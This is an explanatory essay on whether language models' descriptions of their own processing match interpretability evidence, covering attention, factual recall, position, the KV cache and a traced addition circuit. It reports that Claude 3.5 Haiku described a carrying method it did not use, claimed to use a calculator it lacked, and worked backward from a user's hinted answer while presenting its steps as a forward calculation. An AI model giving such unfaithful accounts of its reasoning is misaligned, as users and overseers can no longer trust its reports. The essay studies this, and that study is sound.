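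The test's meaning depends on which positions are blocked from attending to "Priya". A head at "emailed" may already have copied the name there, so the answer position could get it without attending to "Priya". Blocking every later position from attending to "Priya" would prevent this, but it is nearly the same as deleting the name from the prompt. Any model that needs the name would then fail, however it described looking back. For a fair test, the experimenter has to block particular positions and state in advance which ones the model's description implies.

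Checking where the attention weights are high is a shortcut that researchers debated in 2019, mostly in studies of recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

The researchers did not consistently find that attention weights matched each word's effect on the prediction, or that different weights changed the prediction. On short film-review sentences, they ranked words by attention and by how much the prediction changed when they left each word out. The average correlation between the two rankings was about 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but the researchers found other weights, concentrated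 on words such as "was", that left the prediction essentially unchanged. Randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the new weights did not come from a trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for alternatives one review at a time, which gave them a lot of freedom in choosing weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished *an* explanation from *the* explanation. Other weights would have worked, but the actual ones may still have contributed to the prediction.

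They also proposed checks, the first of which was to train networks with equal attention weights on every word. On one news dataset the score barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, so learned attention weights contributed little there. In another check, they used the trained weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. On a task of identifying patients with diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.753, against 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights trained to differ from the originals. On a similar task about anaemia, though, the deliberately different weights did just as well as the originals.

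I think both sides had a point that carries over to transformers.

The mixing of information between words before the attention layer helps to explain why. In Jain and Wallace's results, attention agreed better with importance in networks without this mixing (a correlation of 0.69 instead of about 0.39, on a second measure). In a recurrent network, the vector at "was" already contains information about "waste", so attending to either word brings in similar information. The same is true of a transformer after its first few layers.

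An attention weight is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word counted for or against the prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) points out that most tests ignored this distinction and checked only how important the word was.

Transformers add a further problem called the attention sink, where one token, usually the first, receives much of the attention from other positions. In Qwen-2.5-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found a head in layer 5 that gave 99% of its weight to one position. A classifier identified the text's topic from that position 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions that did reveal the topic received less than 1% of the attention. High weights therefore don't confirm a claim like "I looked back at the start of your message" on their own, because they often reflect a sink.

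*Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) found that, in two models that process images and text, attention only weakly predicted the effect of removing part of an image. Attention weights can suggest which heads to block, but the evidence comes from blocking them. No published study seems to have used this method to test a model's own remark that it looked back at a word.

### Feed-forward layers: "I recalled the fact"

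A user asks a model which country Rome is in, and it answers "Italy" and adds, "I recalled that fact." If feed-forward layers work as a memory lookup, the layers at "Rome" should write information about Italy into the residual stream, and attention heads should move it to the position where the model produces its answer.

Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the test with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The experimenter saves a feed-forward output from the Paris run and inserts it into the Rome run, and the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". To test a model's claim that its feed-forward layers supplied the fact, the experimenter would swap their outputs at the subject token, "Rome". If the swap had no effect in any group of layers, the claim would look false.

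A successful swap is still ambiguous, because the patch might transfer the city instead of the country, and a later layer could then recall the country. A second question would help to separate these cases. If the same patch also changes the answer about Rome's river from the Tiber to the Seine, it probably carries the identity of the city. If the prompt mentions that Rome is in Italy, the model may have copied the answer from the text, so "recalled" would be the wrong word even if the answer is right.

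Causal tracing, a method Meng and others introduced in 2022, made experiments of this type well known. They added noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought it back. Restoring feed-forward outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, was especially effective. This encouraged the view that those layers store facts.

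Later work weakened that inference. Noise may put the network in an unnatural state, so many researchers now prefer to swap in a different real subject, as in the Paris example. Self-repair can also hide a layer's role. Restoring an activation shows that it carries enough information to recover the answer, but not that the layer's weights store the fact.

The size of a layer's output is not much of a guide either. Ruscio and colleagues removed the dominant direction from feed-forward outputs at one position, which in one case reduced the output's size by 80%. A classifier could still identify the topic of the text from the residual stream about as well as before. These experiments examine recall itself, and none tests a model's statement that it recalled something.

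### Positional encodings: "I know this is the fifth word"

For a purely rotary model, part of this claim can be settled without an experiment. Adding the same number to every token's position doesn't change the attention scores, because they depend on position only through the distance between tokens.

In the first layer, the queries and keys before rotation are also unchanged, because they come from embeddings that contain no position. So the attention weights stay the same, and so do the head outputs, since rotary encoding doesn't change the values. The feed-forward layer then receives the same vectors, and the second layer starts from the same residual stream. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the final logits don't change, apart from rounding.

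A text numbered from 1 to 20 therefore gets the same answers as one numbered from 1,001 to 1,020. If "I know this is the fifth word" means that the model reads a 5 from its positional encoding, it is false. (The original transformer is different, because it adds a position-specific pattern to each embedding.)

The model can still compute the position, because the fifth token has four tokens before it and the sixth has five. Suppose a head gives equal scores to every token so far, and the start token has a value of 1 while all others have 0. At position $n$, the head's output is $1/n$, which is 0.2 at the fifth token and about 0.167 at the sixth. A later layer could turn this into a count.

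Ruscio and colleagues found signs of this route and another one in three models. They measured how much absolute position explained about attention after accounting for distance. When they let tokens also attend to later text, which gave every softmax the same number of terms, the effect fell to between 9% and 35% of its original size. The remaining effect came from position information in the residual stream, some of it traceable to the start token. The effect was strongest over the first five tokens and small after about 25, so it would be a poor way to tell that a word is the 300th.

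The first token's special role seems to depend little on its position number. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gave the first token's key a random position number in five models, and the attention sink at that token did not shrink substantially.

Counting is impossible when a text consists of one token repeated, with no start token. Every position then has the same value vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the residual stream is identical at every position in every layer, and the fifth copy is indistinguishable from the first. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that real rotary models have trouble telling the first token from repeated ones.

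Word position is a further step from token position, since a word can be several tokens long and a chat prompt usually has other text before it, so a model has to count from some landmark. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies a case of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line will break. To do this, it must estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break, although it sees only tokens.

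The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count, they averaged the residual stream after the early layers. The resulting 150 points lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Removing those dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, which suggests they are fairly specific to line breaking.

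The team then changed the count without changing the text. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters so far, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the count with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. The same test would suit a claim about the fifth word. A researcher could find the representation of the count, set it to seven, and see whether the model gives the seventh word. If the answer doesn't change, the model is not using that representation.

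Claude counts characters differently from how a person would describe counting. Several heads in the first layer attend to the previous line break for a set number of tokens, then spread their attention over recent ones. Each head roughly estimates the count by multiplying a number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and then corrects for long or short tokens. A head that stays on the line break for four tokens would start with an estimate of about 16 characters. Together, the first layer's five main heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 0.97.

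Other heads compare the count with the line width. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so the sum of their outputs represents the remaining space more precisely than any one head does. Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word.

So "I estimated the length from the tokens since the last line break" would be close to accurate for this model, while "I counted the characters one by one" and "my positional encoding told me" would both be false. But the study tested how Claude breaks lines, not how it describes doing so. The result also may not apply to all models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, found that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

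### The KV cache: "I kept it in mind"

Any answer that depends on earlier text also depends on the cached keys and values. If "I kept it in mind" means only that the cache was involved, it is true of almost every answer, and the user learns nothing from it.

Experimenters can make the claim more specific by changing particular cached entries while the text stays fixed. To measure what a set of entries $u$ contributes, *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* blocks attention to it and records the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

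$$\Delta(u) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full cache}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{cache without } u)$$

A value near zero means that the model could do without those entries, though other entries may hold the same information.

In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) replaced cached entries instead of blocking them. After a model read a question, they overwrote the question's entries from a chosen layer upwards, either immediately or after the model had written part of its answer. One replacement was all zeros. Another came from a blank prompt, which kept the chat formatting but replaced the user's words with the letter "a" repeated to the same length.

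Qwen3-4B normally got 90% of school-level maths problems right. It still got 88% right when the entries in the top six of its 36 layers were replaced with blank ones from the first step of the answer. Using zeros instead in the same layers reduced its score to 48%, and using zeros in the top nine reduced it to 1%. In the lower layers, either replacement ruined the answers if it was made before the model had written anything. The overall pattern was similar in four models from three families.

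The blank entries show that the upper layers mostly need entries of the right form. Testing only zeros might have led an experimenter to conclude that those layers still use the question. One likely reason for the different results is that a key of zeros gives a score of 0, whose exponential is 1, so the position still takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues could not say which part of the form matters, such as the length or the markers that show who is speaking.

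The timing results should be read with more caution. With the top nine layers replaced, the model reached 87% accuracy if blank entries went in after it had written 25 tokens, but it reached that accuracy with zeros only if they went in after about 170. The median answer was 147 tokens long, so more than half of the answers would probably have ended before the zeros went in.

The model still needs the question as a whole. *Random Attention* (2026) tested ways of shrinking the cache in reasoning models and found that dropping the prompt's entries was catastrophic, but dropping random parts of the model's written reasoning was not. The reasoning often repeats itself, while the prompt appears only once.

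"I kept it in mind" can also mean that the model worked something out earlier, didn't write it down and used it later. A test of this claim should swap cached entries between positions that contain the same text in both runs. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) used rows of dots placed before the answer to a sum in which one number was a fact the model had to recall. The researchers copied the cached entries at the dots from one problem into another. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the second run's candidates, though a full swap would have put it first. The dots were identical, so the change must have come from what the model had computed there.

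*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) applied the same idea to a model choosing between numbers, editing a feed-forward layer just before the answer. The first digit stayed the same, but the edit altered the key-value cache and could change what followed. Swapping all the affected cache entries reproduced the other continuation exactly. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the effect, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used a similar design, with an edit at layer 43. The effect at the next token appeared just above that layer, where the cache could first carry it.

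These experiments show that a model can use information in its cache that isn't in the text, but they don't show that it can report that information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested reporting directly by injecting a concept vector into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked in a second turn whether someone had injected a concept. Only the cached entries from the first turn could reveal the injection, because the text was the same with and without it.

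With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The injection also did not change answers to simple factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

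A less reassuring control used questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The injection moved those answers by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions it moved them more than the answers about injection. Some of the "yes" answers about injection could therefore reflect general uncertainty. Stronger evidence is that the model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. It did so almost every time for programming and 89% of the time for death, but never for cats or bread.

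The model did about equally well when the prompt falsely stated that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights. Its "yes" depended on the cache's contents, but the model apparently couldn't identify which of its parts they had changed.

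## Addition: a fluent account that does not match the circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's explanation of how it did a sum with a trace of the computation that produced the answer. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had "added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1" and then added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9.

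This is the method taught in schools, and the answer is right. But as an algorithmic self-account, the explanation is true only if the network computed those intermediate values and used them to reach 95, and the trace showed a different method.

### How the researchers traced the sum

A single neuron in a feed-forward layer is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's feed-forward layers using units that are easier to interpret. Each of these units, called features, ideally stands for one recognisable property, such as "a number ending in 6".

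$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the feed-forward layer's output. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because a feature that reads from layer 3 can help reproduce the output of layer 3 and of every later layer. Training rewards accurate estimates and penalises many features being active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

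The researchers then substitute the features for the feed-forward layers and draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The influence of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If the feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 2, and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the later feature's input. All such contributions add up to the total input because the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

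An attribution graph therefore shows what information attention heads moved between positions, but it doesn't show why the heads attended where they did. The graph is also only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features in Claude itself and observing the output.

### A rough total and a last digit

Ameisen and colleagues examined the features active at the equals sign in "calc: 36+59=". To see what each one responded to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The features formed parallel paths.

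One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. (The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.)

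The lookup step looks like a memorised entry in an addition table. The network needs some step of this kind, because one feature can't detect a total directly from two digits. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate parts, one for each number:

$$h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$$

Both sides of $h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$ contain the same terms, so they are equal. If $c$ includes the threshold, the feature is active exactly when $h$ is positive. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5.

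The team tested the graph by reversing the activations of selected features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features made the last-digit path collapse but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The researchers warn against giving the exact digits much weight. Reversing the features for rough size weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path.

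The lookup feature also works outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Comparing Claude's explanation with the circuit would be unfair if the model added differently in conversation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in the conversation that led to the explanation and found the same input, lookup and sum features as in the bare sum. The follow-up question could not have changed how the model reached "95", because the question came later and the model produces each token using only the text before it.

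### How other studies describe arithmetic in language models

Other researchers have studied arithmetic in openly available models, mostly without transcoders. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short problems such as "226 – 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that only a few attention heads mattered. Each of these heads copied one number or the operator to the last position.

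The feed-forward layers in the middle and later parts of the model then produced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a simple classifier could not read the answer from the last position until layer 16. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good performance. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number fell in a certain range or a result had a certain remainder. Many small increases in score together favour 158, although no single neuron gives the answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and could assign 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable type of rule.

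Another account starts from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models can then add with a "clock" method, in which the angles of the two numbers add up to the angle of their sum:

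$$\frac{360^\circ}{T}\,a + \frac{360^\circ}{T}\,b = \frac{360^\circ}{T}\,(a + b)$$

On the circle with $T = 10$, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The full turn corresponds to the carried ten, which this circle does not record. On the circle with $T = 100$, the number 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. A small error in reading the $T = 100$ circle does not change the answer if the $T = 10$ circle gives the last digit.

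The forum version of *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Ameisen and colleagues see their two paths as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the clock method. They add that circles can't describe some of Claude's features, such as one for sums that start with 95.

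In a third study, *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate neurons for each digit in Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used an interchange intervention, which copies the activations of a group of feed-forward neurons from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying only the activations of the units-digit neurons from the second problem into the first should change the first answer to 573.

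In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed to exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for Llama 3 70B were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. So the digit groups affect the answer but don't fully control it, even though they included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average in Llama 3 8B. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are fragments of these groups. For example, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group.

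In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) asked where in the text the calculation happens. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15, and removed as much communication between tokens as they could. For the first 15 of the 32 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over other problems containing the same token, so the vector held nothing specific about the rest of the sum. In the next two layers, only the last token could attend to the others. In the remaining layers, it could no longer do so. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right.

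Almost all of the transfer depended on five of the 64 attention heads in those two layers. One of the five attended to the first number, one to the second and one to the third. The head for the first number was in the later layer, so that number arrived after the other two. The self-account "I added the first two numbers, then the third" would therefore be doubtful.

The researchers also tested the restricted model on additions and subtractions of two numbers written as word problems or Python code, and it solved almost none of them. However, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that three Llama 3 models used a shared set of feed-forward neurons for symbols, word problems and code. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying those neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one corrected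 more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The formats seem to differ mainly in how the numbers reach these neurons.

| Account | Attention heads | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | bring information about both numbers to the equals sign | estimate the size, look up the last digit, combine the two |
| Bag of heuristics (four models) | copy each number and the operator to the last position | raise the scores of answers that fit simple patterns |
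| Helix and clock (three models) | give outputs that fit the helix | give outputs that fit the helix |
| Digit circuits (four models) | bring the numbers to the last position | compute the digits in separate groups of neurons |
| Last-token computation (Llama-3-8B) | move the numbers in two middle layers | do most of the calculation at the last position |

In most of these accounts, attention heads fetch the numbers and feed-forward layers calculate. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* instead reports that feed-forward layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues note that this study used models fine-tuned on arithmetic, which may explain some of the difference.

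None of the accounts describes the procedure in Claude's explanation. A better self-account would have been "I estimated that the total was a bit over 90, and I know that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5."

### Checking the explanation one step at a time

The first step of the explanation, "added the ones (6+9=15)", partly matches the lookup feature, which combines the 6 and the 9. But that feature leads to "ends in 5", and the graph contains no 15, so the explanation is wrong about the result of this step.

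If Claude had "carried the 1", the sum of the ones would have affected the tens digit. In Claude's graph, the tens digit comes from the size path, which works with the approximate value of each number. It starts from "near 36" and "near 60" rather than 3 tens and 5 tens, so its estimate already includes the extra ten without a carry.

The best evidence against carrying is that the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact when the researchers disrupted the ones digits. The answer 98 is weaker evidence because 9 + 9 is 18, which also carries a one, so the school method would give 98 too. A stronger test would insert the lookup feature for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 and 2. The school method would then give 83, because 3 + 5 is 8 with no carried one to add, while combining an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

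Baeumel and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B, but in the opposite direction. They started with 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and replaced the values of the units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. If those neurons also passed on the carried 1, the answer should become 582. Otherwise it should become 572. The probability of 572 rose the most, and the probability of 582 rose much less. The researchers concluded that the model probably handles carries somewhere else.

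Other models may use a carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work by Yu and Ananiadou, who found components specialised for carrying in GPT-style models. But Llama-3.1-8B added almost as well after Sutter and colleagues deleted the directions that had seemed to hold a carried one. The same explanation could be more accurate for one model than for another, even if both give it word for word.

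The last step, "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)", has no clear counterpart in Claude. The tens neurons in Llama 3 8B come closer, since they respond to the tens digits of both numbers. The word "then" is also wrong for Claude, whose two paths run in parallel. It would fit even less well for Gemma 2 9B, which writes a three-digit answer one digit at a time from the left. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons that were sensitive to the units while the model was producing the hundreds digit.

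The evidence that Claude has no carry is partly a failure to find one. The transcoder misses some of the model's computation, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful…* also showed, in a small network whose workings were known, that these transcoders can represent a computation of several successive steps as a sum of single steps, which the penalty on active features can encourage. A carry is a successive step, so a transcoder could in principle miss it. But the studies of Llama 3 used other methods and also found little sign of the school procedure. Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore probably does not carry, while the statement "I used the last digits, 6 and 9" is well supported.

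### Was the explanation meant to describe the process?

One could object that this asks too much of the explanation. People who ask how someone got 95 often want to see why 95 is right, and Claude's reply shows that. On this view, the reply describes only the function the model computed, addition, and not the internal process.

The problem is that the reply describes a method as well as the function. The function maps 36 and 59 to 95, while the intermediate 15 and the carried one belong to one particular method of adding. "I added the two numbers" would have been a true description of the function.

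A user can still read the reply as a worked solution that the model wrote afterwards, which is correct and useful for checking the answer. But it doesn't describe how the model adds, so it doesn't help to predict where the model will go wrong. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake on 31 + 52, which has no carry. A model that combines a rough total with a last digit could be off by ten in either direction on either sum if its estimate is poor. A user who believed the explanation would check only the sums that involve carrying.

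The model was also asked how it got the answer, and its reply was in the past tense, with "I" as the subject. Most readers would take that as a report of what happened.

### Why the model explains a method it did not use

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition in one way and to do it in another. Its training text contains many explanations of sums, mostly by people who learned to carry, and the model learned to produce similar text. But when it has to give the answer at once, training adjusts the weights to make the right number more likely, which favours any method that works, including ones nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that the model gets no hints from human explanations about how to calculate in its head.

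Nothing in this process compares the explanation with the circuit. The proposal is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. The published trace covers the answer "95", so we don't know which features produced the words "carried the 1". We also don't know whether the model can put features like "near 92" into words at all.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) offers some indirect support. The study gave five models expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3 and asked them either to calculate the result or to spell out the expression in words. The two tasks relied on largely different circuits for the same expressions, while calculating from digits and calculating from number words used similar circuits. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling-out circuit could also do the calculations reasonably well under one definition of a circuit.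 Spelling out a sum is also much simpler than explaining how one solved it, so the study doesn't show that explanations have a circuit of their own.

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes the reverse mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4 stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but when asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and used the same two numbers as a worked example. Zhang argues that models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out along separate pathways. The paper's broader claim that the architecture rules out reliable calculation is out of date. The example still fits the proposal by Lindsey and colleagues, because if the two skills develop separately, a model can do either one well and the other badly.

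People also give confident explanations that don't match the causes of their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by judging what plausibly caused it, without observing the actual cause, and noted that outside observers tend to give the same explanations.

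Claude's explanation fits this pattern, since anyone who had been to school could have given it. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that such explanations are sometimes correct, when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A model's correct description of itself therefore does not show that it observed anything about itself.

The parallel between people and Claude is weaker for arithmetic than for stockings. Children who learn to add on paper learn the procedure from an explanation, so an adult who says "I carried the one" is often right, whereas Claude had no such lesson linking the explanation to the procedure.

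### Steps written before the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined problems for which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps before the answer. In one, it had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5. The attribution graph showed that the model used the square root of 64, as it had written.

In another problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. In one response, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the model seems to have guessed. The researchers add that it may have done something their method can't detect, such as favouring common cosine values.

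They then told the model that the user had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The next step was again to multiply by 5, so a cosine of 0.8 would lead to the user's answer. The model wrote a cosine that began with 0.8. The graph showed that this number came from the 4 in the hint and the 5 in the next step, since 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and about 0.92 if it is in degrees. The model had worked backward from the user's answer to get the cosine, although its written steps presented the calculation in the usual order.

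The researchers checked this in two ways. First, they suppressed the features for 4, 5 and "divide by 5", which moved the model away from answering 0.8. Second, they changed the user's suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, the written steps consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model always wrote that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though sometimes after second-guessing itself.

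Changing the hint requires no access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user could try it. This test can show that the steps depend on the hint, but steps that don't change could still misdescribe the computation, as the explanation of 36 + 59 did. The researchers could not explain why the model used the hint in one problem and not in the other. The reason probably lies in which tokens the attention heads attend to, which attribution graphs don't explain because they treat the attention weights as fixed.

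## What a model can read of its own earlier processing

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already written "95" when it explained how it had added 36 and 59. Its explanation didn't match the circuit it had used. The model might have had access to some of its earlier computation and failed to report it, or it might have had access only to the text of the conversation.

### The argument that only the text carries over

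People who think that a model has only the text usually reason as follows:

1. A language model runs once for each token, and each run is a separate computation.
2. When a run ends, the only thing that passes to the next run is the token it produced.
3. That token doesn't reveal how the model chose it.
4. A report on an earlier computation is a guess unless something from that computation reaches the report.

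If all of this is true, a model explaining its "95" is in the same position as a stranger who reads the conversation. It can work out how someone might add 36 and 59, but it can't look back at how it added them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) requires any introspective report to have "internality", which means that the state must influence the report by an internal route and not through text the model has already written. If the argument above is right, no report on earlier processing could meet that requirement.

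A token carries little information from one run of the model to the next. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) puts a token's capacity at about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, since $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$. Each run also reads the keys and values from every earlier position, which take up about 2.6 million bits per token in Llama-3-70B.

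Information moves up through the layers in the residual stream and across positions through the keys and values, so earlier internal states can influence later computation. The writer known as Janus, among others, has made this argument, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues put a summary of it into one of their prompts. In a forum post about their experiment, the same team (vgel, Vaněk and colleagues) calls transformers "stateful within a conversation".

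Janus also counted the routes. From the keys and values at one position to an attention layer $n$ layers higher and $m$ positions later, there are

$$\binom{m+n}{n}$$

of them, because that is how many ways there are to divide $m$ steps to the right among $n+1$ attention layers. For 20 layers and 20 positions, the count is about 138 billion. This refutes the claim that nothing but the token carries over. It doesn't show that a trained model uses any of these routes when it describes itself, and none of them leads to a lower layer.

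### Information moves only upwards

Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out normalisation, each layer makes its keys and values from the output of the layer below:

$$k_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} W_K^{\ell}, \qquad v_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell}$$

The state $h_i^{\ell}$, at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, can affect later positions only in layers above $\ell$, unless it changes which token the model writes. If an experimenter changes only this state, layers 1 to $\ell$ at a later position give the same results as before, because their keys and values come from states after layer $\ell-1$ or lower. Layer $\ell+1$ is the first whose keys and values depend on the changed state. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) describe the same restriction in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*.

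Take a model with 80 layers, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and suppose it is about to answer the question about the dentist. At the last token of the prompt, it forms a state that stands for "the new day is Thursday". How much use later tokens can make of that state depends on where it forms:

| State forms after layer | First layer that can read it at a later token | Layers left to work on it |
|---|---|---|
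| 20 | 21 | 60 |
| 60 | 61 | 20 |
| 79 | 80 | 1 |
| 80 | none | 0 |

If the state forms after layer 60, the model has 20 layers in which to read it at a later token and turn it into words. Waiting for more tokens doesn't help, because a token that picks up the state in layer 61 can pass it to another token only in layer 62 or above, so the information can move between tokens at most 20 times. What layer 80 adds only helps choose the next token and never enters the cache, because no higher layer makes keys and values from it.

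A model can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only through the tokens it writes. Once the model has written "Thursday", the word enters at layer 1 and all 80 layers can use it. This is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps a model.

The restriction causes measurable failures. Tirosh and colleagues cite work by Biran and others on two-step questions, where a model sometimes completes the first step too late for the remaining layers to do the second. Copying the late state back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. A model's description of its own workings could fail for the same reason if the relevant state forms too late for the remaining layers to describe it.

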